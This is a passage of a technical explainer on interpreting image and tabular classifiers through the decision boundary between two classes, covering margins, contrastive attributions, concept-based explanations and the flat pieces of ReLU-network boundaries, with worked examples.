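# Explaining classifiers through the boundary between two classes

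## What the boundary between two classes is

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs of dogs into breeds. The boundary between two classes is made up of the inputs where a tiny change is enough to switch the answer from one class to the other. Many modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, so nobody can tell from reading the program what it uses to distinguish one breed from another. Most explanation methods explain a single answer, such as why the model classified a particular photograph as a husky. A boundary explanation describes what separates two classes for the model, such as husky and malamute, in terms that should hold for many photographs.

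Classes need to be explained in pairs because explaining them one at a time can fail to show how they differ. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes a network with separate classes for Alaskan Malamute and Siberian Husky, whose explanations looked nearly identical. The malamute explanation was hardly about malamutes, since the network gave the images illustrating it an average probability of 0.14 for Alaskan Malamute and 0.37 for Eskimo Dog.

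### Scores and margins

A classifier's input is a list of numbers. For example, a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a digit is a list of 784 brightness values. This list can be treated as a point in a space of 784 dimensions, called the input space. The classifier computes a score (or logit) for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. This divides the input space into regions, one for each class.

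The margin between class A and class B is the score of A minus the score of B on the same input. Predictions depend only on such differences, because adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, even if the amount varies from input to input. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) note in *Dynamics to decision* that the differences, not the individual scores, determine the regions.

Suppose every input is a pair of numbers, x and y, so the input space is a plane. There are three classes, with scores x for A, −x for B and y for C.

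| Input (x, y) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | −2 | 1 | A |
| (−1, −3) | −1 | 1 | −3 | B |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | A and B tie |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | all three tie |

This is a small example of a multiclass linear classifier, in which every score is a weighted sum of the input's numbers (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and Ma, 2026, *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals*). A has the highest score on the right of the plane, B on the left, and C in the wedge at the top where y is larger than both x and −x.

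### A tie is not yet a boundary

The margin between A and B is x − (−x) = 2x, which is zero on the vertical line x = 0. Only the lower half of that line is the boundary between A and B, because above the origin C has a positive score while A and B both score zero. Moving from x = −0.5 to x = 0.5 at height y = 1, A's score overtakes B's, but the prediction stays C throughout. The same move below the origin changes the prediction from B to A.

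*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct definition. An input p lies on the boundary between classes i and j if, for every ε > 0, there is an input q less than ε away from p such that the classifier predicts i for one of the two and j for the other. So the classifier must assign p itself to i or j, and must assign the other class to inputs arbitrarily close to p.

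Applying this to (0, −1) requires a rule for ties, so we assign them to the class that comes first in the alphabet. The prediction is then A at (0, −1) and B at any point slightly to the left, such as (−0.001, −1), so (0, −1) is on the boundary. At (0, 1) the prediction is C, and it doesn't change until the input moves by about 0.71. This input is therefore not on any boundary, even though A and B tie there exactly.

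*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) uses a definition that is easier to calculate with: the boundary is the set of inputs where at least two classes share the maximum score. For a given pair among k classes, this gives one equation (the two scores are equal) and k − 2 inequalities (no other class scores higher). In the example, the equation is x = 0 and the inequality is y ≤ 0.

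The two definitions agree nearly everywhere, but they can differ where scores touch without crossing. Suppose two classes have scores x² and 0 on a number line. They tie at x = 0, but the first class has the higher score on both sides, so if the tie also goes to the first class, the prediction never changes. The definitions can also differ at junctions. In the three-class example, the alphabetical rule gives the origin the prediction A. Read literally, the definition from Lee and colleagues then puts the origin on the boundaries of A with B and A with C, but not on the boundary of B with C.

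Leaving out the inequalities makes a larger difference, and some well-known papers do so. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) defines the boundary between two classes as all inputs where the two scores are equal. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) restricts the notion to a "neighboring class" but still includes the whole set where the margin is zero. Both definitions would count the upper half of the line x = 0 as boundary between A and B. Panahi and colleagues explicitly exclude it by stating that an equality below the maximum is not an active decision boundary. The looser definition may do little harm in practice, since the search procedure of Karimi and colleagues stops whenever it reaches a third class. But an explanation that applied the definition literally would describe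 a choice between A and B at inputs where another class scores higher than both.

### Adjacent classes

Two classes are adjacent if their regions share a boundary. In the example, all three pairs are adjacent. A and B meet along the half-line going down from the origin, A and C along the one going up to the right (y = x), and B and C along the one going up to the left (y = −x).

A classifier with k classes has at most k(k − 1)/2 boundaries between pairs of classes, because each class can pair with k − 1 others and the product k(k − 1) counts every pair twice. The maximum is 45 for the ten digits and 499,500 for the thousand classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers commonly use to train image classifiers.

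A classifier can have far fewer boundaries than pairs of classes. One that sorts temperatures into cold, mild and hot has two boundaries, not three, because a temperature can't go from cold to hot without passing through mild. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) suggests that an ImageNet model might well have a boundary between two kinds of fish but none between planes and alligators. This is a guess, and checking it requires an algorithm that searches for a point where the two classes tie for the highest score.

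Whether two classes are adjacent depends on all the others. If we add a fourth class D to the example, with the score d − y for some fixed number d, we get the model that *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) uses for places where several regions meet. If d = 0, D occupies the wedge at the bottom of the plane, including the entire half-line that used to separate A from B, and the four regions meet only at the origin. If d = 0.1, C and D share an edge of length 0.1, and A and B do not touch. If d = −0.1, A and B share a short edge, and C and D do not touch. The scores of A and B are the same in all three cases. Shifts of this size do occur when a network is quantized, which means storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory, and they can split one such junction into several.

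Two classes can also be adjacent when almost no inputs come near their boundary. In the three-class example, this would be true of A and B if inputs with negative y hardly ever occurred. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore measure, for each pair of classes, how much of the probability of the inputs lies along the part of the boundary where the two classes actually meet.

### Flat boundaries, convex regions and feature space

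A hyperplane is the set of points where a weighted sum of the coordinates has a fixed value. It is a line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three, and it has counterparts in higher dimensions. A hyperplane cuts the space into two half-spaces. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, as a disc does and a crescent does not. Half-spaces are convex, and so is any overlap of half-spaces, which is called a polytope. In the example, the region of A is the overlap of the half-plane x > 0, where A beats B, and the half-plane x > y, where A beats C. The regions of every linear classifier are overlaps of half-spaces in the same way, so they are convex and have flat boundaries.

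A neural network is not linear in its inputs. It passes the input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and the possible values at a given layer form that layer's feature space. The last step, which turns the final list into scores, is usually linear. In Yousefzadeh's example, a Swin Transformer (a type of image network) trained on ImageNet, this step turns 1,536 numbers into 1,000 scores. When the last step is linear, the boundary between two classes in the last feature space is a piece of a hyperplane. It ends where a third class's score overtakes both of theirs, like the half-line in the plane. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) derives the same result in general form. In the input space the same boundary may be curved, because the layers before the last step can bend it.

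The boundary is flat in feature space, but features are harder to interpret than pixels. A viewer can make sense of pixels, at least collectively, but coordinate 812 of a feature space means nothing to anyone until somebody works out what makes it large. A direction in feature space that people do recognise, such as floppy ears, is called a concept.

Terminology varies between papers. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) uses "feature space" to mean the input space, where the features are things like a patient's age and cholesterol level.

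### One prediction, one boundary, the whole model

In the three-class example, the explanation of the prediction for the input (3, 1) is that A wins because x is 3, which puts A two points ahead of C and six ahead of B. The explanation of the boundary between A and B is that the sign of x decides between them, and y matters only in that it must not be positive where A and B meet. Explaining the whole model requires all three half-lines. Lee and colleagues likewise define a classifier's boundary as the union of the boundaries between all pairs of classes.

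Lam, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that explanations of a single image are sensitive to noise in that image and do not carry over to others, while a simple model that approximates the entire network is usually too simple to match it. Explaining one boundary is a middle course, because the explanation covers many inputs but is still narrow enough to be readable.

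There are several ways to explain a classifier through the boundary between two classes. One method splits the margin between the predicted class and a chosen alternative, the foil, into contributions from parts of the input, to explain why the model chose A rather than B. For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) recovers a set of linear classifiers, each valid on one convex polytope, whose flat boundaries together form the network's boundary. Lam and colleagues enclose as many images of one class as they can in a single convex region of feature space, and the number of images inside is the region's coverage. Labbaf and colleagues use logical proof to find regions of the input space where the predicted class cannot change. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating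 the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) labels random points on both sides of a nearby part of the boundary and fits a linear boundary to them, without using the model's internals. Karimi and colleagues generate boundary examples, which are inputs to which the network gives almost equal scores for the two classes. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* uses a hyperplane to separate the internal activations typical of A from those typical of B, then looks for the concepts that distinguish the two sides.

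### Faithful and plausible explanations

Let A be camels and B cows, and let x measure how sandy the ground looks. Most people would accept an explanation that mentioned humps, but it would be wrong because this classifier separates the two classes by x.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reaches its output. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual basis for the prediction. They also argue that human approval cannot test faithfulness, since people who could recognise the true explanation would not need one. To show that usefulness cannot test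 it either, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model works.

Recent experiments suggest that a model may behave well even when the explanations of its behavior are unfaithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares ways of training image models to ignore a planted shortcut, a cue that correlates with the class in the training data but isn't part of the class. Some methods made explanations more plausible but improved their measured faithfulness less consistently. Another could make the model more robust to a change in the shortcut while making its explanations less faithful.

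Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define, because nobody can observe a model's reasons directly. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses, every test is therefore a proxy with its own assumptions. Two common proxies start from the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important. Sufficiency keeps only those parts and checks that the model's score stays high, while comprehensiveness deletes them and checks that the score drops. Suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains either "superb" or "delightful", and a review contains both. An explanation that marks only "superb" passes the sufficiency test perfectly but fails the comprehensiveness test completely. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three measures (sufficiency,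 comprehensiveness and one that compares predicted with actual changes in the score) can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They trace the disagreement to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, such as what exactly the explanation claims and which comparisons count as evidence.

Their analysis concerns single predictions, but the same choice arises for boundaries. In the three-class example, "the sign of x separates A from B" describes the margin perfectly everywhere in the plane, but it describes when the answer switches between A and B only for y below zero. Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the yes-or-no verdict with a question of how faithful an explanation is, for which models and in which part of the input space. Experimenters can make that question easier to answer by planting a synthetic feature in the training data, so that they know what the model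 ought to rely on before they explain it.

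## Why one class rather than the other: explaining the difference in scores

The case for explaining boundaries rests on three claims: that people who ask why a model chose class A usually want to know why it chose A rather than B, that evidence shared by both classes cannot explain that choice, and that only the boundary matters, not how confident the model is on either side of it. The third claim is the most doubtful, and it matters a good deal because most methods explain the margin at inputs far from the boundary, where the margin reflects confidence as well as the decision.

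### People ask for contrasts

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton asks why the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University in Australia in 1979 rather than to Oxford. One cause of his going to Monash was that he wanted to be where he had good friends, and he had good friends there. But he also had good friends at Oxford, so this wish doesn't explain why he chose one over the other. An invitation from Monash does explain it, provided that Oxford did not invite him too.

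Lewis proposed that we explain "E rather than F" by citing a cause of E that would not have been a cause of F. Lipton objects that some causes meet this condition without explaining the contrast. If both universities had invited Lewis, the invitation from Monash would still have been a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, but it would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton therefore asks for a cause that made the difference, which usually means a cause on one side with no counterpart on the other. The explanation then depends on the foil. If a sprinter took steroids, that explains why he won rather than a rival who took none, but not why he won rather than a rival who also took them. Floppy ears may likewise explain why a model predicted beagle rather than husky, but not why it predicted beagle rather than English foxhound.

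Lipton leaves open how to decide which absent cause is the counterpart of the present one. This is easy for a classifier because it computes both scores from the same input, so the counterpart of a feature's effect on A's score is its effect on B's score.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews research on how people explain things and concludes that they explain why one event happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open it. According to Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, some philosophers hold that all scientific explanations are contrastive and others that none really are. Boundary explanations depend only on the weaker claim that people often want a contrast, which is hard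 to deny when a model has confused two breeds of dog. Someone who asks "why A?" with no particular alternative in mind may need several boundaries explained, or none.

### Evidence that both classes share

Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Adding the same function g(x) of the input to every score doesn't change the predictions or the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

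Many explanations of a single score use its gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same g to every class's score adds the gradient of g to each of these lists. Since g is arbitrary, this can turn the explanation into anything without changing the model's predictions or probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image network by making all scores depend strongly on one corner of a late layer, which changes the heat maps computed from scores but not those computed from probabilities.

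Adding g to both scores doesn't change the margin, because the subtraction cancels it. The margin between A and B is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so two models with the same probabilities always have the same margins.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that explanations of single scores usually look sensible because a network's score for a class also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of that class. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs, in ways that strengthened or weakened this property, and the gradients became more or less explanatory accordingly. If they are right, a heat map for "beagle" largely shows what makes a picture look like a beagle, and much of that would make it look like a foxhound too.

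### Does only the boundary matter?

*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, by Vlassopoulos and colleagues, goes further, arguing for three reasons that an explanation of a classifier should depend only on the boundary, not on the probabilities. First, developers usually train classifiers to be accurate, so the probabilities are often badly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the model is right. Second, people care about decisions. Someone refused a mortgage wants to know what would have changed the bank's answer, not what would have moved their estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61. Third, a probability may mix the influence of several nearby parts of the boundary without describing any of them accurately.

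The consequences of this view are stricter than they look. Let M be the margin between A and B, and multiply it by a function q that is positive everywhere. The product qM has the same sign as M at every input, so the predictions and the boundary don't change. By the product rule, its gradient is

∇(qM) = q∇M + M∇q.

On the boundary, M is zero, so the second term vanishes. This leaves the old gradient multiplied by a positive number, which changes its length but not its direction. Away from the boundary, the second term remains and can point in any direction, because we can choose q. With more than two classes, multiplying every score by q has the same effect on every margin.

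The classifier that tells camels from cows by x, the sandiness of the ground, has margin x. Let y be the size of the hump. If q = e^y, the new margin is x·e^y.

| Input (x, y) | Margin x | Its gradient | Margin x·e^y | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | (2.7, 0) |
| (3, 0) | 3 | (1, 0) | 3 | (1, 3) |
| (−2, 0) | −2 | (1, 0) | −2 | (1, −2) |

Both models call an animal a camel exactly when x is positive, so the hump never affects the answer. Yet at (3, 0) the second model's gradient makes the hump look three times as important as the sand. The gradient accurately describes the model's confidence, since raising y from 0 to 1 at that point lifts the probability of "camel" from 0.953 to 0.9997. But it is misleading as an explanation of why the model chose "camel".

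So anyone who accepts the premise in full has to reject every explanation that uses the gradient of the margin at points off the boundary, which includes most contrastive methods. The reasons for accepting it in full are not that strong. Bad calibration is a reason to distrust a probability as a forecast, but an explanation of how the model arrived at it can still be accurate. The mortgage example works because the bank gives a yes or a no. If the bank also set the interest rate by the estimated risk, the applicant would care about the difference between 0.62 and 0.61. A doctor who orders another test whenever the model is less than 90% confident has in effect drawn a new boundary at a probability of 0.9, which q does move. It seems more reasonable for an explanation to depend on whichever outputs people act on. Often they act only on the predicted class, and then the objection to explaining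 the margin far from the boundary holds.

In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue geometrically that when a classifier has a single flat boundary, only the direction perpendicular to it faithfully explains the classification. A network's boundary has many flat pieces, and the gradient at an input may be perpendicular to the extension of one of these pieces into a place where no boundary exists. They therefore take the gradient at the nearest input with a different prediction. Finding that input exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases, so they run several search procedures and keep the closest point found. On ImageNet, the gradients at the image and at the boundary point differed by 8.48 in an ordinary network, but by only 0.41 to 2.25 in three networks trained to resist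 small malicious changes to the input.

Wang and colleagues define their map using the gradient of the predicted class's score, so adding g to all scores would still change it. Using the gradient of the margin at the same point would avoid this, and multiplying by q would change only that gradient's length.

They also propose a variant of integrated gradients that uses the nearest boundary point as the baseline. Integrated gradients is a widely used method that adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's total by how much that feature changed. In the camel example, the variant gives the hump no credit because the nearest boundary point differs from the input only in x. In other cases, though, the credits can change even when the boundary doesn't. If the boundary were x + y = 0, the margin x + y would give each feature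 a credit of 1 at the input (1, 1). Multiplying that margin by e^y would leave the boundary unchanged but give 1.7 to x and 3.7 to y.

### Models that agree on answers but not on reasons

Explanations differ between real models that give the same answers. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained five models on each of 24 tabular datasets with two classes. Four were built from decision trees, which split the data on one feature at a time, and the fifth was a linear model, logistic regression. The paper then explained the test cases on which all five agreed, using SHAP, which credits each feature with its average effect on the output over all possible orders of revealing the features. It compared the explanations from two models by rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the features in the same order of importance.

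The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and a linear one. One dataset, COMPAS, concerns the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend. For defendants whom both XGBoost, a tree-based model, and logistic regression rated as high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in XGBoost and age in logistic regression.

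Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model. If an outcome depends on the product of education and experience, trees can represent that product, while a linear model has to divide its effect between separate terms. A further experiment used identical training data for all models to rule out chance differences in training. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds correlated perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression correlated at only 0.369. The perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings and the two runs probably produced the same model. Neural networks of the same type disagreed substantially in 34.4% of comparisons, which Thackshanaramana concedes the theory does not explain. The gap between tree-based and linear models also shrank from 0.261 to 0.078 when another explanation method, LIME,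 replaced SHAP.

These results don't show that the rescaling problem occurs in practice. All five models gave the same answer on only 68.3% of test cases on average, so they cannot all have had the same boundary, and accurate explanations of different boundaries may well differ. Isolating the effect of confidence would require pairs of models with the same boundary but different margins, like the two camel classifiers. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also cautions that low agreement between explanations is not conclusive evidence that two models work differently.

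### Heat maps of a contrast

The simplest contrastive explanations are heat maps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to an output. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) gives an example of how this can fail when the output is a single score. A network assigned a picture of a bird probabilities of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, highlighted the bird for both classes. Blurring the pixels that counted against albatross should have made albatross more likely, but its probability fell below 0.05.

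Wang and Wang take the map for class A and subtract a weighted average of the maps for all other classes, giving more weight to classes with higher scores. For gradient-based methods, the result is the map for the probability of A, up to a constant factor. When only A and one other class are plausible, nearly all the weight falls on that other class, so the result is close to a map of the margin. In the bird example, blurring the pixels where the new map is negative raised the probability of albatross to 0.835.

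Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments and obtained similar numbers, after correcting a faulty equation and learning from Wang and Wang that their paper gave the wrong size for the changes to the images. They could not reproduce the look of the heat maps. In one test they blurred everything except the regions that favoured the second most likely class. The probability of that class relative to the top one rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.759 with the contrastive version. When one class dominated, the positive regions of the two kinds of map performed almost identically. They also remark that the contrastive version's success is partly to be expected, since the test measures the same probability that the method explains. On vision transformers, a newer type of image network, most Grad-CAM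 maps seemed unrelated to the image.

Because these maps explain a probability, adding g to every score leaves them alone, but multiplying every score by q can change them.

### Splitting the margin among concepts

A heat map shows where the evidence is, but not what it is. If the bird's head is highlighted, the model may be responding to its colour, its shape or the bill. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, divide the margin among concepts instead of pixels. They worked with a ResNet50, a common image network, trained on ImageNet.

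Their method first collects the activations, the values that the network computes at its second-to-last layer, for images of the target class A. It then applies non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each image's activation as a sum of a few fixed directions, called concepts, each multiplied by a strength. Neither the directions nor the strengths can be negative, so the concepts never cancel each other in the activation. Visser and colleagues used ten concepts per class. For a new image, the method keeps the directions fixed and finds the ten strengths that best rebuild its activation.

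The next step applies integrated gradients to the margin as a function of the ten strengths. The baseline sets every strength to zero, so no concept is present. The importance of concept i is its strength uᵢ times the average slope of the margin with respect to uᵢ along the straight line from the baseline to the actual strengths.

When only linear layers follow, this simplifies a great deal. Let cᵢ be the direction of concept i, and let w_A and w_B be the weights with which the last layer computes the two scores. The score of A is then w_A·(u₁c₁ + … + u₁₀c₁₀) plus a constant, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The score of B has the same form, so the margin is

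M = u₁(w_A − w_B)·c₁ + … + u₁₀(w_A − w_B)·c₁₀ + constant.

The slope with respect to uᵢ is (w_A − w_B)·cᵢ, which is the same everywhere along the line, so averaging it changes nothing. The importance of the concept is therefore

uᵢ × (w_A − w_B)·cᵢ,

the strength of the concept times its effect on the margin per unit of strength. A positive value favours A and a negative one favours B.

A concept's contribution to the difference in scores is its effect on one score minus its effect on the other. Suppose a concept has strength 2, and each unit of it raises the beagle score by 3 and the foxhound score by 2.5. It then adds 6 to the beagle score and 5 to the foxhound score, so it adds only 1 to the difference. An explanation of the beagle score alone would rank this concept highly, even though it barely separates the two breeds.

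Visser and colleagues found this pattern in their main example, beagle against English foxhound, a pair that the network often confuses. Concept 9 mattered a great deal for beagle in general but much less for this pair. Concept 2 came from images of beagles but counted strongly in favour of foxhound. Several important concepts raised both scores, so their effects on the difference largely cancelled. More of the same ten concepts clearly favoured beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network seldom confuses with a beagle.

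Adding g to every score changes the contribution to beagle and the contribution to foxhound by the same amount, so only their difference has a fixed meaning. We can still compare foils, because the contribution to beagle is the same for both and g cancels when we compare foxhound with ridgeback.

Multiplying by q does less harm here than it does to pixel gradients, at least if it happens before the concept strengths are computed. If q multiplies an image's whole activation, all ten strengths change by the same factor, so the concepts keep their relative importance within that image. But in an average over many images, those with a large q would have more weight.

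### How well the concepts hold up

Visser and colleagues tested the rankings by deleting concepts and measuring how the margin changed. They first set a concept's strength to zero in the rebuilt activation. This is a weak test because, with linear layers above, the margin falls by exactly that concept's importance. A more demanding test removed the concept's direction from the network's real activation. The real activation contains whatever the ten concepts missed, and the directions overlap, so removing one also removes part of the others.

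This second test covered 202 pairs of classes, with the top two concepts deleted each time. Deleting concepts chosen by the contrastive ranking moved the margin further in the expected direction than deleting concepts ranked at random. The contrastive ranking's advantage over a ranking by importance for the target class alone was clear mainly for concepts that favour the foil. That makes sense, because a concept that strongly supports beagle will often support beagle over foxhound too, but a list of what matters for beagle does not show that concept 2 supports foxhound.

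Visser and colleagues also tested whether the top concepts are specific to the pair. They used ImageNet's class hierarchy, in which a beagle is also a dog, a carnivore and a mammal. They intervened on the top two concepts and measured the change in the margin between the two classes and the change in a broader contrast, such as all dogs against everything else. They then divided the first change by the sum of both, so a value near 1 means that the concepts affect the pair's margin far more than the broader contrast. For beagle against foxhound, the value was relatively low when the broader group was dogs or carnivores, so the concepts chosen to separate the two breeds also carried a lot of information about dogs in general. Across the 12 target classes tested, the value tended to rise with more distant foils and with broader groups. Part of the rise with distance would be expected with any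 method, because removing something dog-like lowers the scores of both beagle and foxhound but barely changes the score of a vehicle.

The ten concepts come only from images of the target class, so when the target is beagle, they may not include a feature that foxhounds have and beagles lack, even if the network relies on it. The same boundary also gets two different explanations, depending on whether "beagle rather than foxhound" is explained with beagle concepts or "foxhound rather than beagle" with foxhound concepts. Visser and colleagues suggest using a single set of concepts for all classes as a next step. The rebuilt activation is only an approximation, so the contributions add up to the approximation's margin, not the image's. Visser and colleagues advise trusting the order and signs of the contributions more than their sizes.

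### Separating the activations of two classes

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, by Herdt and Otero Baguer, separates the two classes before extracting concepts. The method takes up to 60 images that the network assigns to each class and records the activations at every position in a hidden layer. It keeps the positions that contributed most to the prediction and fits a hyperplane that separates those of class A from those of class B. In the images of class A, it then discards every position on B's side of the hyperplane and gives the others more weight the further they lie from it. Non-negative matrix factorisation reduces the remaining activations to six concepts, and the viewer sees each one as a small crop from a real photograph.

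Such an explanation is tested by joining the six crops into one picture and showing it to the network. When the method explained Alaskan Malamute alone, the network gave that class an average probability of 0.14. When the method contrasted malamutes with Siberian Huskies, the average rose to 0.50. This result covers only one pair of classes, and the test generally worked poorly at this layer of this network. Crops for a class explained alone led to the right prediction for only 22% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

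Three of the six malamute concepts from the contrast showed dog feet on grass, plain grass, and what looked like the tops of human heads, none of which distinguishes the breeds. The separate explanations had not revealed this. To test whether a person in the picture affected the classification, Herdt and Otero Baguer pasted one into sixty images that the network had classified as huskies. The average probability of husky fell from 0.377 to 0.265 and that of malamute rose from 0.203 to 0.265. A black patch in the same place lowered both probabilities slightly, to 0.342 and 0.189, so covering part of the picture doesn't explain the shift towards malamute. However, they used only one cut-out person, taken from an image that the network had classified as a malamute, so something other than the presence of a human could be responsible.

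They also applied the method to a network that detects tumours in tissue samples, and contrasted basal cell carcinoma with trichoblastoma, a tumour that looks very similar. Explaining each tumour separately gave much the same concepts. Contrasting them highlighted white gaps inside the tumour and the outer layer of skin, both of which fit known differences between the diseases. Masking the 20% of pixels furthest on the trichoblastoma side of the hyperplane raised the average peak probability of carcinoma in trichoblastoma images from 0.013 to 0.408. The reverse masking, applied to carcinoma images, lowered the probability of both tumours rather than raising that of trichoblastoma.

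The main difficulty is that the hyperplane is distinct from the network's own boundary. It can separate the two collections of activations by any difference between them, even one the later layers don't use. Herdt and Otero Baguer tested for this by taking images of one class and shifting their activations perpendicular to the hyperplane, towards the other class. They tried ten distances and kept the best. If the hyperplane captured what the network uses, the prediction should have switched. They counted a switch only if the new class had a probability of at least 0.1. The prediction switched in 34.3% of the sampled pairs for an ordinary ResNet50, and in 79.5% for a ResNet50 trained to resist malicious changes, the network behind the malamute result.

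## The flat pieces that make up a network's boundary

Herdt and Otero Baguer had to fit their hyperplane to example images, and it often missed what the network used. In a network built from ReLU units, the boundary consists of flat pieces whose equations follow from the network's weights, so no fitting is needed. But there can be far too many pieces for anyone to read.

### Why the pieces are flat

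A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If the result is positive, the unit outputs it unchanged and is "on". Otherwise, it outputs zero and is "off". Every input to the network therefore produces an on/off pattern, which lists the state of each unit.

Take a network with one hidden layer. Let the matrix W hold the units' weights and b their constants, so the units' sums for an input x are Wx + b. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The units' outputs are then D(Wx + b). Let the row v hold the last layer's weights for class A minus its weights for class B, and let c be the same difference between the constants. The margin is

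M = vD(Wx + b) + c = (vDW)x + (vDb + c).

While the pattern stays the same, D is fixed, and the margin is a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant. Setting the margin to zero gives a hyperplane. In a deeper network, each layer has its own D, and multiplying out the layers still gives one weighted sum.

The inputs that share a pattern form a cell, and every cell is a convex polytope. A first-layer unit is on in one half-space and off in the other. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the sum of each second-layer unit is also linear in x, so its state restricts the cell to another half-space. The same applies to each later layer, and the cell is the overlap of all these half-spaces.

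A deeper unit switches along a surface that bends wherever it crosses the switching line of an earlier unit, so the surface is not a single hyperplane across the whole input space. Gaines and Bi (2026) draw an example in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, using a network with two inputs, three units in the first layer and one in the second. The first-layer units divide the plane into seven cells. The second-layer unit switches along a ring of six line segments, which cuts six of those cells in two and makes 13 in all.

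*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) shows how a single hyperplane in the last feature space produces many flat pieces in the input space. Each cell has its own linear function from inputs to features, and tracing the hyperplane back through that function gives at most one flat piece per cell.

### A network with two units

Let the score of A be ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and the score of B be 1. The margin is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1, and the cells are the four quadrants of the plane.

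| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cell | Margin in the cell | Boundary in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ = 1, between (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| on | off | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ − 1 | x₁ = 1, from (1, 0) downwards |
| off | on | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0 | x₂ − 1 | x₂ = 1, from (0, 1) to the left |
| off | off | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | −1 | none |

What separates A from B depends on the cell. In the first cell x₁ and x₂ count equally, in the second only x₁ counts, and in the third only x₂ counts. In the last cell the margin is −1 everywhere, so neither input has any weight and the prediction is always B. Finding what would have turned (−1, −1) into an A therefore requires looking in another cell.

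Each equation holds only inside its own cell. The point (−1, 1.5) lies on the B side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, because its coordinates add up to 0.5. But unit 1 is off there and contributes 0 instead of −1, so the margin is 0 + 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the network predicts A. The error grows with distance from the cell. At x₁ = −10, the extended line wrongly assigns every point with x₂ between 1 and 11 to B. An explanation that gives a piece of the boundary without its cell is therefore incomplete and may be false.

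An edge between cells is not necessarily a boundary between classes. Moving from (−0.5, −1) to (0.5, −1) crosses the line x₁ = 0 and switches unit 1 on, but the prediction stays B. Also, every cell is convex, but the region assigned to a class need not be. For example, (3, −3) and (−3, 3) both belong to A, but their midpoint, (0, 0), belongs to B.

### OpenBox

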